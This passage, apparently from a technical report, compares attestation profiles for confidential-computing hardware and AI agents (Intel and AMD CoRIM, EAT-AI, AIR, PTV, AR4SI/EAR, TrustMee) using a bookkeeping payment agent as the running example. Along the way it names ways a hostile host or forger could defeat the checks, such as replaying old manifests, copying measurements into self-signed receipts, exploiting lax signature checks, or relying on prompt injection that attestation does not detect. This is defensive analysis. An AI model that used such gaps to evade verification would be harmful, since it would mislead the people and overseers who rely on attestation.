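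Exact rules are also easier to test. For the version check, a developer can try versions 7, 8 and 9 against a minimum of 8 and expect only 7 to fail. Two companies that write verifiers independently can run the same tests and compare results. Such tests would be much harder to write for a general claim like "the platform is adequately patched".

The Intel draft is not yet precise enough to deliver all of this benefit, because two programmers could follow it faithfully and build verifiers that give different results. Suppose a customer accepts either UpToDate or SWHardeningNeeded, and a server's status is UpToDate. Under the draft's definition of list membership, the server passes because its status is on the customer's list. But the draft's later comparison procedure requires every entry on the customer's list to appear in the evidence, so the server fails because it does not have both statuses.

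Masks, which select the bits to compare, have a similar problem. Base CoRIM rejects a comparison if the mask and the value have different lengths, while Intel's profile adds zeros to a mask that is too short. In CoRIM, the verifier ignores any bit whose mask bit is zero. If Intel intends the same meaning, a mask that is too short would leave some flags unchecked. Both faults should be simple to fix, and shared tests would probably have exposed them.

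A specific profile also lets a vendor respond quickly to a flaw. Once verifiers support the fields, Intel can sign a manifest with a higher minimum or a new advisory without anyone having to write new code or agree on a new general claim. The speed depends on verifiers getting the new manifest. CoRIM requires them to discard expired and revoked manifests, but the validity period is optional. If a supplier omitted it and a hostile host controlled the verifier's downloads, the host could keep supplying an old manifest with a minimum of 7.

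### The case against

A customer who adopts Intel's profile depends on Intel's plans and judgement as well as its chips. Intel has a commercial interest in which machines count as UpToDate and in how long it keeps assessing older ones. AMD removed the version values from its BreakFAST notice. When a vendor does not publish these values, a customer can do little, even if the profile has a field for the minimum version, because someone still has to supply the number.

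The profile cannot compensate for a broken root of trust. A forger with a stolen key, as in TEE.fail, can copy all sixteen component versions from a healthy server, so the forgery would pass even a precise comparison.

Each new kind of hardware also adds work, because somebody must write and maintain its profile and every verifier must then support it. Arm already has separate profiles for CCA and PSA, and Intel has a second one, *Intel POE CoRIM Profile* (Bronk, 2026), which was published in July 2026 and expires on 24 January 2027. This work can stall, as it did with the AMD draft, whose latest dated copy is more than a year old. If the bookkeeping firm moved to AMD servers today, the customer would be working from that draft.

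Hardware without a profile may be excluded. If the credential store accepts only manifests and evidence under Intel's profile, it rejects an AMD server or a new maker's chip, however secure. That limits the firm's choice of cloud provider and makes it harder to leave Intel after a serious flaw in its hardware.

Beaney and colleagues note that an implementation of Intel's profile need not involve Intel products, and another maker could certainly use its "at least" comparison or advisory list. But the profile requires exactly sixteen component versions, and fields such as the certification enclave's identifier have no obvious meaning on other makers' hardware. A maker that invented values for them so that a parser would accept the data would give customers false precision.

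### No fields for an agent

None of these profiles describes an AI agent. Intel's fields identify a processor platform, its patch level and the program or virtual machine that the host loaded, but they do not identify a model, a system prompt, the permitted tools or the person who authorised a payment.

Existing fields could carry some agent data. CoRIM can hold reference values for numbered registers, so the firm could hash the system prompt into a TDX runtime register and publish the expected value for the verifier to check. But Intel's profile does not assign any register to a system prompt, and another firm might use the same register for its tool list. The customer would have to learn from the firm or from the agent's measured code which register holds the prompt hash, and a verifier written for a different firm's agent would misread that register.

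## Attestation profiles meant for AI agents on any hardware

Several documents propose fields that Intel's profile lacks, such as a hash of an agent's model, and are meant to work with chips from more than one maker. None is an adopted standard. The IETF's remote attestation working group developed EAT (Lundblade et al.), but the agent profiles are individual drafts, which anyone may submit.

EAT leaves the encoding, signatures, required claims and freshness checks to a profile. For an agent, the profile must also specify how to compute each new value, for example which of a model's files to hash.

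A fair test of the profile is to have two programmers independently write verifiers from it for the bookkeeping customer, using the same approved hashes and policy. If one verifier releases the bank credentials and the other withholds them in response to the same token, the profile is missing something important.

### EAT-AI and its thirteen claims

Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, define thirteen claims that describe an agent. Their profile, EAT-AI, is an individual draft. Version 01, dated 23 February 2026, expired on 27 August 2026, and no version 02 has appeared. A token for the bookkeeping agent might look like this in CBOR's readable notation, with comments between slashes:

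```
{
  10: h'...16 bytes...',              / nonce from the customer /
  270: "payment-agent-v8",            / software name /
  -75000: "urn:uuid:...",             / model name /
  -75001: [-16, h'...32 bytes...'],   / SHA-256 hash of the model /
  -75005: 0.5,                        / privacy budget in training /
  -75006: [-16, h'...32 bytes...'],   / SHA-256 hash of the input policy /
  -75011: ["https://bank.example/pay"] / addresses it may call /
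}
```

The number before each colon identifies the claim. The first two claims come from EAT, and the rest are new. One signature covers all of them, but some values can be measured by software and others are only asserted.

| Claim | Contents | Can measured software establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| ai-model-hash | Hash of the weights and architecture | Yes, by hashing the model on loading |
| model-arch-digest | Hash of the model's computational graph | Yes, in the same way |
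| input-policy-digest | Hash of the rules on what input the agent may act on | Yes, but the hash does not show that anything enforces the rules |
| allowed-apis | Addresses the agent may call | Only if the software reads the list it enforces |
| allowed-slice-types | Kinds of virtual mobile network the agent may manage | Only if the software reads the list it enforces |
| ai-sbom-ref | Link to a list of software components, or its hash or an extract | It can hash the list but not confirm that the list is accurate |
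| ai-model-id | Name of the model | No |
| capabilities | General functions, in free text | No |
| training-data-id | Name of the training dataset | No |
| training-geo-region | Countries the training data came from | No |
| dp-epsilon | Privacy budget used in training | No |
| data-retention-policy | How long the agent keeps data, such as "24h" | No |
| owner-id | Person or organisation responsible | No |

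The training claims are the clearest examples of asserted values, because training ended before the agent's TEE started and probably took place on another company's machines.

The sample token's privacy budget of 0.5 is the epsilon (ε) of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. In its simplest form, for every possible trained model m:

P(m, trained with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(m, trained without them)

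With ε at 0.5, including one person's data can make any outcome at most 1.65 times as likely. To check this guarantee, a customer would need evidence from the training run. The usual methods for training neural networks guarantee only a weaker form of the inequality, which adds a second number, δ, to the right-hand side. EAT-AI has no claim for δ, so two models with the same dp-epsilon may offer different protection.

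Messous and colleagues contrast their work with *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, an earlier draft that has also expired. They describe that draft's claims as abstract capabilities and their own as "measurable, cryptographically verifiable". By the table above, three of their claims fit that description and three more partly fit it. EAT-AI's own capabilities claim is a list of free-text descriptions.

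The profile has no claim for the system prompt or the tool list and lists them only as possible later additions. If someone at the firm deleted the instruction to get approval before a payment, every value in the sample token could stay the same.

### Two wrong hash numbers

Each hash in an EAT-AI token comes with a number that identifies the hash algorithm. These numbers are supposed to match *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)* (2017), a registry kept by IANA, the body that records the internet's protocol numbers, and last updated on 13 November 2026. Two of the three numbers in EAT-AI's explanation are wrong.

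| Number | Meaning in EAT-AI | Meaning in the registry | Hash length under the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| -16 | SHA-256 | SHA-256 | 32 bytes |
| -43 | Not used | SHA-384 | 48 bytes |
| -44 | SHA-384 | SHA-512 | 64 bytes |
| -45 | SHA3-256 | SHAKE256 | 64 bytes |

The registry matches RFC 9054, Schaad's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)*, which assigned these numbers. The registry has no number for SHA3-256.

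If the firm follows EAT-AI and sends a SHA-384 hash of its approved model with the number -44, a verifier that also follows EAT-AI accepts it. A verifier built on a standard library, however, reads -44 as SHA-512 and rejects the model because the hash is 48 bytes long instead of 64. The draft's full sample token does not show programmers which algorithm to use, because both of its hashes have the number -44 but are 30 bytes long, which fits neither algorithm. These hashes are presumably placeholders.

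This error at least tends to cause wrongful refusals rather than wrongful releases, and correcting it would take a minute. The draft's other omissions need more work. It calls for a hash of the model's "canonical serialization" without defining one. The same weights saved in two file formats have different hashes, and a large model is usually split across many files, which two programmers might combine in different orders.

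A receiver may not recognise an EAT-AI token, because the draft has a profile name but gives no value for the claim that identifies a token's profile, and its examples leave that claim out. Its claim numbers are in a range for private use, so another company could already be using one of them, such as -75001, for something else. The draft also makes none of its claims mandatory and does not choose a signature algorithm. It only recommends tying claims to hardware evidence "where available", so a token signed on an ordinary laptop could conform.

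### Tokens inside tokens

EAT allows one token to contain others, and EAT-AI uses this for machines that run several agents or models. The firm's server might have one outer token containing a token for the payment agent and another for the marketing agent. The payment agent's token could contain an entry for its language model and one for a smaller model that reads scanned invoices, each with its own hash. If the language model is behind another company's API, its entry would have only a name, which the verifier could compare with an endorsement from the provider.

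The parts can also have different signers. In one arrangement, the platform's owner signs the outer token, the company operating the agent signs the agent's token, and each model's maker signs that model's entry. A lead verifier passes each part to a specialised verifier that has the right keys.

The draft is inconsistent about who vouches for the model's hash. In its first diagram, the TEE measures the model. Messous and colleagues explain that this is meant to ensure that a "trusted parent" reports the hash, not the agent itself. In the second diagram, the operator signs the token that contains the hash. The difference matters to a customer who distrusts the bookkeeping firm, because the hash is then the firm's own assertion instead of software-measured, unless the measured code generated the firm's signing key and kept it inside the TEE. The draft has the platform's owner endorse that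 key, but the endorsement does not show where the private key is kept. The draft also does not explain how to tie a nested token to the report data in an Intel or AMD report.

If the language model's entry passes and the invoice reader's fails, the verifier must reject the whole token unless the deployment's policy allows partial trust. This default is sensible, but the draft doesn't define a format for such a policy, so two verifiers would need private instructions to make the same exception.

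### Attested Inference Receipts

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) covers much less of an agent but specifies it much more tightly. Each receipt describes one inference, meaning one request to a model and its response. Software in the TEE signs the receipt with its own key. The draft is an individual proposal from Tsyrulnikov, who works at Cyntrisec. Version 02, dated 5 July 2026, replaced a version from March and expires on 6 January 2027.

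The most useful claims are hashes of the model, the request, the response and the platform's attestation document, together with a copy of the platform's measurements. Others record the time, the issuer, a sequence number and the memory used.

| Question | EAT-AI | AIR |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | CBOR or JSON | CBOR only, with claims in a fixed order |
| Signature algorithm | Not specified | Ed25519 only |
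| Profile identifier | None given | A fixed web address |
| Mandatory claims | None | Sixteen, with two more optional |
| Unknown claims | No rule of its own | Reject the receipt |
| Freshness | Recommends a nonce or expiry time | Requires a timestamp, and also a nonce or a list of past receipts before a verifier vouches for the TEE |
| Method of hashing a model | Not specified | Three named methods, though naming one is optional |
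| Hardware | Any | AWS Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX |
| Published test cases | None | Nineteen |

Tsyrulnikov even closes a gap in the rules for checking signatures. An Ed25519 signature consists of a point R on an elliptic curve and a number S. With the signer's public key A, a fixed point B, and k, a hash of R, A and the message, the verifier checks whether

[S]B = R + [k]A

The Ed25519 standard also permits a looser check, which multiplies both sides of the verification equation by 8. Somebody can construct signatures that pass the looser check but fail the stricter one, so two correct libraries could give different results for the same receipt. AIR requires the stricter check. Four of its seventeen invalid test receipts have signatures that a poorly implemented verifier might accept.

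Given the same public key and policy, two programmers would therefore probably agree on whether a receipt is well formed and correctly signed, but they could still disagree about its hashes. In Tsyrulnikov's March version, the request hash covers the exact bytes that the software receives. In the July version, what counts as the request depends on the software. If the firm's software hashes only the text of an invoice question and the customer hashes the whole message it sent, the two hashes will differ. Similarly, one of the three methods for hashing a model uses a manifest of its files, but the draft does not specify the manifest's format.

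The two versions have the same profile identifier but are also incompatible in places. In the March version's sample receipt, the security mode is "FullAttestation". A verifier that follows the July version must reject any value except "production" or "evaluation", so it would reject that sample. Intel's draft profile has the same problem with reused identifiers.

Tsyrulnikov allows the security mode to be used only to reject receipts marked "evaluation". The word "production" is no reason to trust a receipt, because dishonest software can write it too. An earlier draft of EAT had a claim in which a device stated its own security level, and the working group removed it for the same reason.

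AIR sorts all eighteen claims by this standard. Twelve rely entirely on what the software reports. The customer can check four against something it already has, such as the original request or a known model hash. The last two, the measurements and the hash of the attestation document, become meaningful only after the verifier checks the platform's own evidence. EAT-AI would be much safer to use if it classified its claims in a similar way.

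### Different registers under the same names

AIR names its measurement slots after Nitro's registers and uses the same names for TDX:

| Slot | On AWS Nitro | On Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| pcr0 | Enclave image | MRTD, the launch measurement |
| pcr1 | Kernel and start-up files | Runtime register 0 |
| pcr2 | Application | Runtime register 1 |
| pcr3 (optional) | Access role in the AWS account | Runtime register 2 |
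| pcr4 (optional) | Identity of the rented server | Runtime register 3 |
| pcr8 (optional) | Signing certificate | Not allowed |

Suppose the customer's policy checks pcr2 because that slot identifies the payment program on Nitro. If the firm moves to TDX, pcr2 holds a register that describes the platform instead. The payment program is more likely to appear in runtime register 2 or 3, both of which the software that writes the receipt may omit. The firm could then run a program with a $900 limit and still send a receipt whose mandatory slots all match.

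The July version addresses this by telling verifiers to require whichever registers identify the program. The March version had no slots for runtime registers 2 and 3, so a TDX receipt could not identify a program recorded only there. Tsyrulnikov also warns that the same slot name may not mean the same thing on every platform, and a separate field identifies the platform the values come from. The common names simplify the parser, but the customer still needs a different rule for each platform.

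AIR has no layout for AMD SEV-SNP, and a verifier must reject any platform type it does not know. If the firm moved its agent to AMD servers, it could not issue a valid AIR receipt until Tsyrulnikov published a new profile.

### What AIR leaves to other procedures

A receipt can pass all of AIR's own checks without coming from a TEE. Anyone can generate an Ed25519 key, copy measurements from a genuine receipt and sign the result. The verifier must therefore get the right public key from a source other than the receipt, and must report whether it has checked only the receipt or the TEE as well.

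For the fuller check, the verifier also validates the platform's attestation document using the platform maker's procedure. It then confirms that the document contains the receipt's signing key and compares each measurement with the receipt. AIR does not define the maker's procedure, so two verifiers could agree that a receipt is valid but disagree about the server, for example if one used Intel's early TCB data and the other used the standard edition.

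The March version left the link between the key and the TEE undefined. The July version specifies it for both platforms. On Nitro, the software puts its public key in a field that Amazon's hardware signs. On TDX, one recommended method fills all 64 bytes of report data:

report data = SHA-512(label ‖ platform ‖ version ‖ connection key ‖ signing key ‖ nonce ‖ other evidence)

A length precedes each variable-length field. Without the lengths, "ab" followed by "c" would produce the same bytes as "a" followed by "bc", and one hash could stand for two different sets of values. The draft also permits other methods, so two programmers who chose different methods could not verify each other's keys.

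Cyntrisec's own software completes the fuller check only on Nitro, where the customer has to trust Amazon. On TDX, its receipts point to a quote generated at start-up, but a different quote contains the signing key. AIR requires receipts to point to the same document that contains the key, so Tsyrulnikov counts those TDX receipts as signed logs, not as proof of a TEE.

Receipts are also a limited record of an agent's work. They do not cover the GPU, so a receipt from a machine with an NVIDIA H100 is not evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode. If the bookkeeping agent called its model twelve times to process an invoice, it would produce twelve receipts with no signed link between them and no separate record of the tools it used. Tsyrulnikov suggests that a future profile could add a hash of the previous receipt and separate hashes for the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool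 calls.

### Prove-Transform-Verify

Damodaran (2026), in *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity*, aims to show that an agent is running an approved model and policy without revealing either. The individual draft, version 00 of 5 April 2026, expired on 7 October 2026 without a successor. It works in four steps:

1. The relying party sends a nonce and, if it wishes, its policy requirements.
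2. The agent returns either ordinary evidence from a TPM or secure enclave or a zero-knowledge proof. It adds a timestamp and metadata about jurisdiction and data storage.
3. If the agent runs on a device without suitable hardware, a gateway attests on its behalf.
4. The verifier returns success, failure or "indeterminate".

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. In Damodaran's example, the statement is that the hash of the agent's configuration matches an enrolled value. The bookkeeping firm could prove this without showing the customer its system prompt. But anyone with a copy of the approved configuration could produce the same proof while running something else, so the proof also needs a link to hardware that measured the running agent. The draft recommends such a link but does not define one.

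Damodaran's earlier draft, from 31 March, named Groth16 as the proof system, but the April version leaves the choice open. The April version reports that a Groth16 prototype took about 187 milliseconds to generate a proof and under 5 milliseconds to verify one. It does not state what the prototype proved, so these times give little indication of how long a proof about a large model would take.

Two separate implementations of PTV could exchange messages but could not check each other's proofs, because the evidence and the proof are byte strings without a defined format. The draft leaves its mapping to EAT for later. It defines three risk levels, but for the highest, which involves agreement among several machines, it does not state whether the agent should send evidence or a proof. The message format also has no signature, so someone who intercepted a message might be able to change the stated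 jurisdiction, unless the evidence inside happened to cover it.

Damodaran acknowledges that PTV cannot detect drift in an agent's behaviour, which may occur after software summarises the agent's earlier conversation or after a prompt injection. The agent's attestation remains valid, which Damodaran calls a "false signal" that the agent still behaves as it did at enrolment.

More surprisingly, the list of undetected changes includes replacing or fine-tuning the model's weights after enrolment. This undercuts the draft's main purpose, because a swapped model is exactly what the customer would want to detect. Repeating the attestation before each payment would not reveal the swap unless the measured software hashed the weights again.

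### AgentVault's TEE field

AgentVault, a set of tools for publishing and finding agents, has a much simpler "TEE profile", version 0.1. An agent's public description may include a TEE type, a web address for attestation, a public key and a comment. Only the type is mandatory, and it can be any text. Customers can search AgentVault's registry for agents that list a TEE.

Two programmers would get the same search results from this profile, but the results show only what each agent's operator wrote. A firm with an ordinary server could enter "AWS Nitro Enclaves" and appear in the list. AgentVault states that its software does not verify the entry and leaves that to the customer. The attestation address needs particular caution because the sample address, which ends in "verify", belongs to the agent's own domain. A customer who accepted its answer without further checks would be relying on the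 firm's own word.

The example type names also mix chip technologies, such as AMD SEV-SNP, with cloud services, such as Azure Confidential Computing. Two agents on similar hardware could therefore have different labels, and a search for one label would miss the agent with the other. The field is useful for finding candidates, provided the customer attests them separately before sending any credentials.

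### The SEAT requirements

In their use cases for the IETF's SEAT working group, Mihalcea and co-authors set hardware independence as an explicit goal. They call for a way to attest over a TLS connection that does not depend on any one technology, such as a TPM, Intel TDX, AMD SEV or Arm CCA. Version 03, from June 2026, expires on 18 December 2026, and the working group has since adopted the document as a draft.

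Hardware independence has a narrower meaning here than in EAT-AI. Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM would keep their own evidence formats. The two sides of a connection would securely agree on a format, and each message would carry a label identifying its contents, so the receiver could pass it to the right verifier. The customer could keep using the same connection software when the firm moved from Intel to AMD, but would still need a verifier for AMD's evidence.

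The use cases are meant only to explain what a protocol should achieve. They leave its design and the rules for judging evidence to others, so two programmers working from the use cases alone could reach different verdicts. The use cases also raise a privacy problem that none of the agent profiles solves. If the customer forwards the agent's evidence to an outside verifier, the verifier learns which agent the customer is using and when.

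The requirements are more demanding about the agent itself. They keep Jiang and Wang's demand for fresh evidence before a high-impact action, and list capabilities, policy settings and permissions as examples of what that evidence should cover. EAT-AI comes closest to meeting them. It has claims for capabilities, input policy and permitted addresses, but the customer would have to accept the capabilities claim without proof and would learn nothing about the prompt.

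## One vendor or many: what each choice gains and loses

Suppose the bookkeeping firm builds its payment program for four platforms: an SGX enclave, a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX, another on AMD SEV-SNP, and an AWS Nitro Enclave. On each one, the program starts, loads a settings file that lists the approved suppliers, and then enforces the $500 limit. The customer wants to write a single policy for all four, which works only to the extent that the four kinds of evidence cover the same facts.

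### One payment program on four platforms

Intel documents the SGX fields in the table below. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) describes the TDX fields. Debian's *abi.go*, a source file for reading AMD's reports, gives the SEV-SNP sizes, and AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes Nitro's registers.

| Question | SGX | TDX | SEV-SNP | Nitro Enclaves | Does the answer translate? |
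|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What code did the host load? | MRENCLAVE, 32 bytes | MRTD, 48 bytes | Measurement, 48 bytes | PCR0 to PCR2, 48 bytes each | Approximately |
| What configuration did the host fix at launch? | CONFIGID | MRCONFIGID and MROWNERCONFIG, 48 bytes each | Host data, 32 bytes | No separate field | Approximately, but not to Nitro |
| What did the program load later? | No field | Four runtime registers, 48 bytes each | No field | Spare registers | Not at all to SGX or SEV-SNP |
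| Can the host debug it? | Attribute flag | Attribute flag | Policy flag | All-zero registers if debugging is on | Exactly |
| Which security updates does the platform have? | Processor and certification-enclave versions | The same, plus the TDX module's version | Firmware version, sometimes with a mitigation bit | No field | Approximately between Intel and AMD, not at all to Nitro |
| What data did the program add? | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | Separate fields for a key, a nonce and other data | Exactly, for a hash of up to 64 bytes |

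The verifier can tell on every platform whether an environment can be debugged, but the evidence for this differs. AMD's evidence includes the policy under which the virtual machine started. The IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), an early version of Glaze's AMD profile, has a flag for whether that policy allows debugging. On AWS Nitro, an enclave in debug mode produces attestation documents whose register values are all zeros, so checking for an approved hash also rules out debug mode.

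The vendors' code hashes are not interchangeable, and they cover different things. According to Anjuna, Nitro hashes the kernel and the application separately, so the firm can update the kernel without changing the application's hash. SGX combines everything in the enclave into one value. The SEV-SNP measurement omits the contents of the page listing the processor features available to the virtual machine. AMD's security processor checks that page separately, but *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, warns that this check helps only if the kernel uses the page at every stage of boot.

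The supplier list is harder. On TDX, a runtime register can hold the list's hash. On SGX and SEV-SNP, the firm would have to include the hash in the report data or add a virtual TPM. The host could instead put the expected hash in CONFIGID on SGX or host data on SEV-SNP at launch, and the measured program could refuse any other list. The firm would then have to restart the program whenever it adds a supplier.

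Nitro's attestation document contains a module ID, a timestamp, the registers, certificates and optional data, but no security version, so a customer cannot require a minimum patch level and has to trust Amazon to install updates. The certificates also expire three hours after AWS issues them, so an auditor who opens a saved document the next day must check the certificate as of the time in the document. An auditor with a saved Intel quote has to find out which TCB data applied when the quote was made.

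### A common format for evidence

The customer's policy can be independent of the hardware if the agent sends its evidence in a common format, the verifier accepts every vendor's format, or the verifier reports its verdict in a common format.

Evidence in a common format is hard to get because most chips don't produce it. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) notes that only some platforms sign their evidence as EATs, and even those tokens may contain proprietary claims that a verifier has to understand. On other platforms, software inside the TEE would have to translate the chip's report and sign the translation. If that software misread AMD's policy flag, the customer would receive a well-formed token with the wrong debug setting and could not find the mistake without the original report.

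*Composite Platform Attestation* (2026), an individual IETF draft dated 31 August, avoids the translation. A program on the machine signs one general token that contains a hash of each device's evidence. The evidence travels alongside the token in its original format, with its original signature. This gives the customer one token to store and compare, but the verifier still needs code for every format.

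The general vocabulary has gaps too. *SoK*, a study of attestation in confidential computing by Sardar, Fossati and Frost, found that the RATS architecture cannot express Intel's local attestation or EPID's anonymous signatures. Local attestation is the same-machine check behind every SGX and TDX quote.

### Common results: AR4SI and EAR

A general profile can standardize only the attestation result and leave each vendor's evidence unchanged. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI; Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines a shared set of grades for verifiers to use. *EAT Attestation Results* (EAR; Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines the signed token that contains the grades. Both are still IETF working-group drafts. The details here come from the May 2026 versions, AR4SI 10 and EAR 04. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page lists newer versions, AR4SI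 11 (30 October) and EAR 06 (19 November).

Under AR4SI, a verifier can grade eight aspects of a machine. They are its hardware, its executables, its configuration, its file system, its identity, whether outsiders can read its running memory, whether it encrypts stored secrets, and where its input data come from. Each grade is a whole number from -128 to 127:

| Tier | Standard values | A verifier's own values | Meaning |
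|---|---|---|---|
| None | -1, 0 and 1 | – | The verifier reached no conclusion, or malfunctioned |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | -2 to -32 | The verifier vouches for this aspect |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | -33 to -96 | The verifier found a problem that some customers may accept |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | -97 to -128 | The verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy |

If the payment program is the faulty version 7 on an otherwise healthy server, the verifier might report:

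hardware = 2, executables = 32, runtime-opaque = 2

The 32 means the verifier recognises the program, but the program has a known bug. "Runtime-opaque" concerns the running memory. EAR adds an overall status that must be no better than the worst grade, so here it is at most "warning". The customer could make it a rule to release the credentials only when all three grades are affirming, and could keep that rule when the firm moves from Intel to AMD.

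Two features of EAR would have helped with problems in the agent profiles. Its profile identifier ends in the draft's version number, so a parser can tell the versions apart. It also has separate nonces for the result and the evidence, so a customer can detect a new verdict based on an old quote.

The grades still depend partly on the hardware. A verifier may leave out a grade that any genuine TEE of the same type would earn, such as runtime-opaque for an SGX enclave, so the credential store needs to know the TEE type to interpret the result correctly. Voit and colleagues state that customers need not treat different types as equivalent. They also leave open how to compare identities across platforms, for example whether Intel's MRSIGNER plus some extra software corresponds to the set of signer IDs on Arm's TrustZone.

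The grades also don't fit AI agents very well. A verifier could count a model file or a system prompt among the "objects" that the executables grade covers, but the customer would see one number for all of them. The grade for input data is affirming only if all the essential data come from other attested machines in good standing. An agent that reads suppliers' emailed invoices would presumably get a warning for its input data and therefore, under the worst-grade rule, a warning overall. A verifier could avoid this by not grading the input data, but then the customer would learn nothing about the data, which is where prompt injections come from.

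A favourable status can mislead a relying party that doesn't read the details. In one of EAR's examples, an Arm virtual machine has the status "affirming" even though the verifier has graded only its identity. Fossati and colleagues explain that the verifier may know the platform but have no reference values for its software, in which case the relying party has to complete the appraisal. A credential store that read only the status would send the bank credentials to any program on a genuine Arm machine.

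Kostal and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA show why it helps to keep the vendor's fields. Their individual draft (version 02, dated 19 July 2026, expiring 20 January 2027) puts detailed Intel and NVIDIA claims inside an EAR for TDX virtual machines with GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In the sample token, the TDX entry has the status "affirming" and a hardware grade of 2, but Intel's status for the same platform is "OutOfDate", with two security advisories. AR4SI's hardware grade for known vulnerabilities, 32, would seem to fit better. The GPU's entry is also "affirming", although the verifier found no reference values for its fuses and some of its firmware. These are only sample data, but a customer who received such a token could catch both problems from the vendor's fields.

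### Veraison, Trustee and commercial verifiers

Someone still has to write software that converts four kinds of evidence into one kind of result. Two open-source projects, Veraison and Trustee, handle the conversion with a separate plug-in for each kind of TEE. Trustee is part of the Confidential Containers project and combines a verifier, a key broker and a service that supplies reference values. The bookkeeping customer could run all three components and keep the bank credentials in the key broker.

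Sadri Sinaki and colleagues see two drawbacks in plug-ins. The verifier's operator has to keep every plug-in up to date, and a new kind of TEE is unusable until all the relevant verifiers are upgraded. Plug-ins also typically run as ordinary code inside the verifier, where they parse certificates and binary data from untrusted machines. Such parsing is a common source of security bugs, and a bug in the AMD plug-in could let an attacker take over the verifier and approve false Intel evidence as well.

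Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Intel also offer verification as a service, which saves work. But Sadri Sinaki and colleagues point out that the cloud providers' services are closely tied to their own platforms and that Intel's Trust Authority supports a fixed set of platforms. A cloud provider also has a conflict of interest when it checks its own machines. A customer who uses a TEE because they distrust the cloud operator gains little from that operator's signed verdict unless they can check the evidence behind it.

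An agent with a GPU may need more than one verifier. Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers*, explain that chip makers may keep reference values private, and that there may be no single organisation with the knowledge or money to check every component. Their working-group draft (version 01, 30 October) describes two main arrangements. In one, a lead verifier splits the evidence, sends each part to a specialist and combines the verdicts. In the other, the verifiers pass the evidence along a chain, and each adds its verdict. For the payment program, Intel's service might check the platform while the firm's auditor checks the code.

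In either arrangement, the customer must trust an additional party. Deshpande and colleagues call the lead verifier a single point of failure, since an attacker who controlled it could approve anything. Someone who stole its signing key could forge approvals for every platform it covers without breaking a chip. In the chain, any verifier could drop evidence or add a false verdict.

AR4SI does not require the verifier to prove how it reached a grade. EAR makes an audit possible. An EAR result identifies the verifier's software, and it can also identify the policies applied and include the complete original evidence, so that a second verifier can repeat the checks. But including the evidence reveals details of the firm's machines to everyone who receives the result, which the firm may not want.

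### TrustMee: evidence with its own checking code

TrustMee, which Sadri Sinaki and colleagues presented in February 2026, moves the vendor-specific code out of the verifier. The attested machine sends the code for checking its evidence along with the evidence. The code is a WebAssembly component, a small portable program that runs in a sandbox, meaning that it can reach only what its host allows. The process has five steps:

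1. The payment program's machine sends its AMD or Intel evidence and the matching component.
2. The verifier checks the component's signature and refuses to run it unless the signing key is on the verifier's list.
3. The component reads the evidence, checks the signatures and certificates, and compares the report data with the expected value.
4. It returns a list of claims, such as the measurement and the firmware version.
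5. The verifier compares the claims with reference values, applies its policy and signs an EAR.

The verifier's own code stays the same for every platform. The maker of a new chip would write a component and get it signed, and existing verifiers could use it without an upgrade.

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built TrustMee as an add-on to Trustee and converted Trustee's existing code for SEV-SNP and TDX into components. The same verifier successfully handled evidence from both. They then timed 100 requests in each setting and compared them with ordinary Trustee:

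| What they timed | Extra time for SEV-SNP | Extra time for TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request, including certificate downloads | 2.7% | 17.2% |
| Whole request, without downloads | About 4 times as long | 8.6% |
| Vendor-specific checks only | About 8 times as long | 6.3% |

WebAssembly cannot use the processor's special instructions for cryptography, which explains much of the slowdown. The TDX results make TrustMee look faster than it should because its component uses a faster library than the Intel one in ordinary Trustee. When both versions used the faster library, TrustMee slowed down about as much as it had with SEV-SNP. Downloads take most of the time in practice, so the slowdown would hardly matter for a bank payment. The team has not tried SGX or Arm CCA, and converting Intel's TDX code already required replacing a library that would not run in WebAssembly.

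The component still has to be trustworthy, because a malicious one could ignore the evidence and return the approved measurement every time. The sandbox would stop it from damaging the verifier or posing as another vendor's component, but the verdict would still be wrong. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that the signed code has no exploitable flaws and that the chip's evidence is sound. They expect the chip maker to sign the component, so AMD would control the chip, its certificates and the program that checks them. The verifier records which component it used, so investigators could trace a false result to the component's signer.

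They also suggest running unsigned components and having the customer's policy check each component's identity. The customer then needs a list of acceptable components instead of a list of signing keys. Old versions are a problem with either method. The attested machine chooses which component to send, so a hostile host could send a genuine AMD component from last year with a known bug, and the verifier would have to know that AMD had withdrawn it.

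The prototype used a single key pair for signing, but a real service would need a certificate system and a way to limit which websites a component can contact. A fixed list of permitted sites would do the latter, but the verifier's operator would have to update it for each new vendor, which is the kind of work TrustMee is meant to avoid.

### Reference values from builds and public logs

Even a perfect verifier only compares a measurement with a reference value, so whoever supplies that value decides what counts as approved. If the bookkeeping firm publishes a hash for version 8 of the payment program, the customer has only the firm's word that the hash matches the source code an auditor read.

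A reproducible build solves this for ordinary software. The developer removes everything that varies from one build to the next, such as timestamps and file order, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets identical files. The auditor can then build version 8 independently and calculate the measurements for all four platforms. Kettle instead compiles the code inside a TEE, but the customer then depends on that TEE as well. Neither method works for a model's weights, because nobody can realistically repeat the training to check them. There, the customer has to settle for a hash from the model's publisher.

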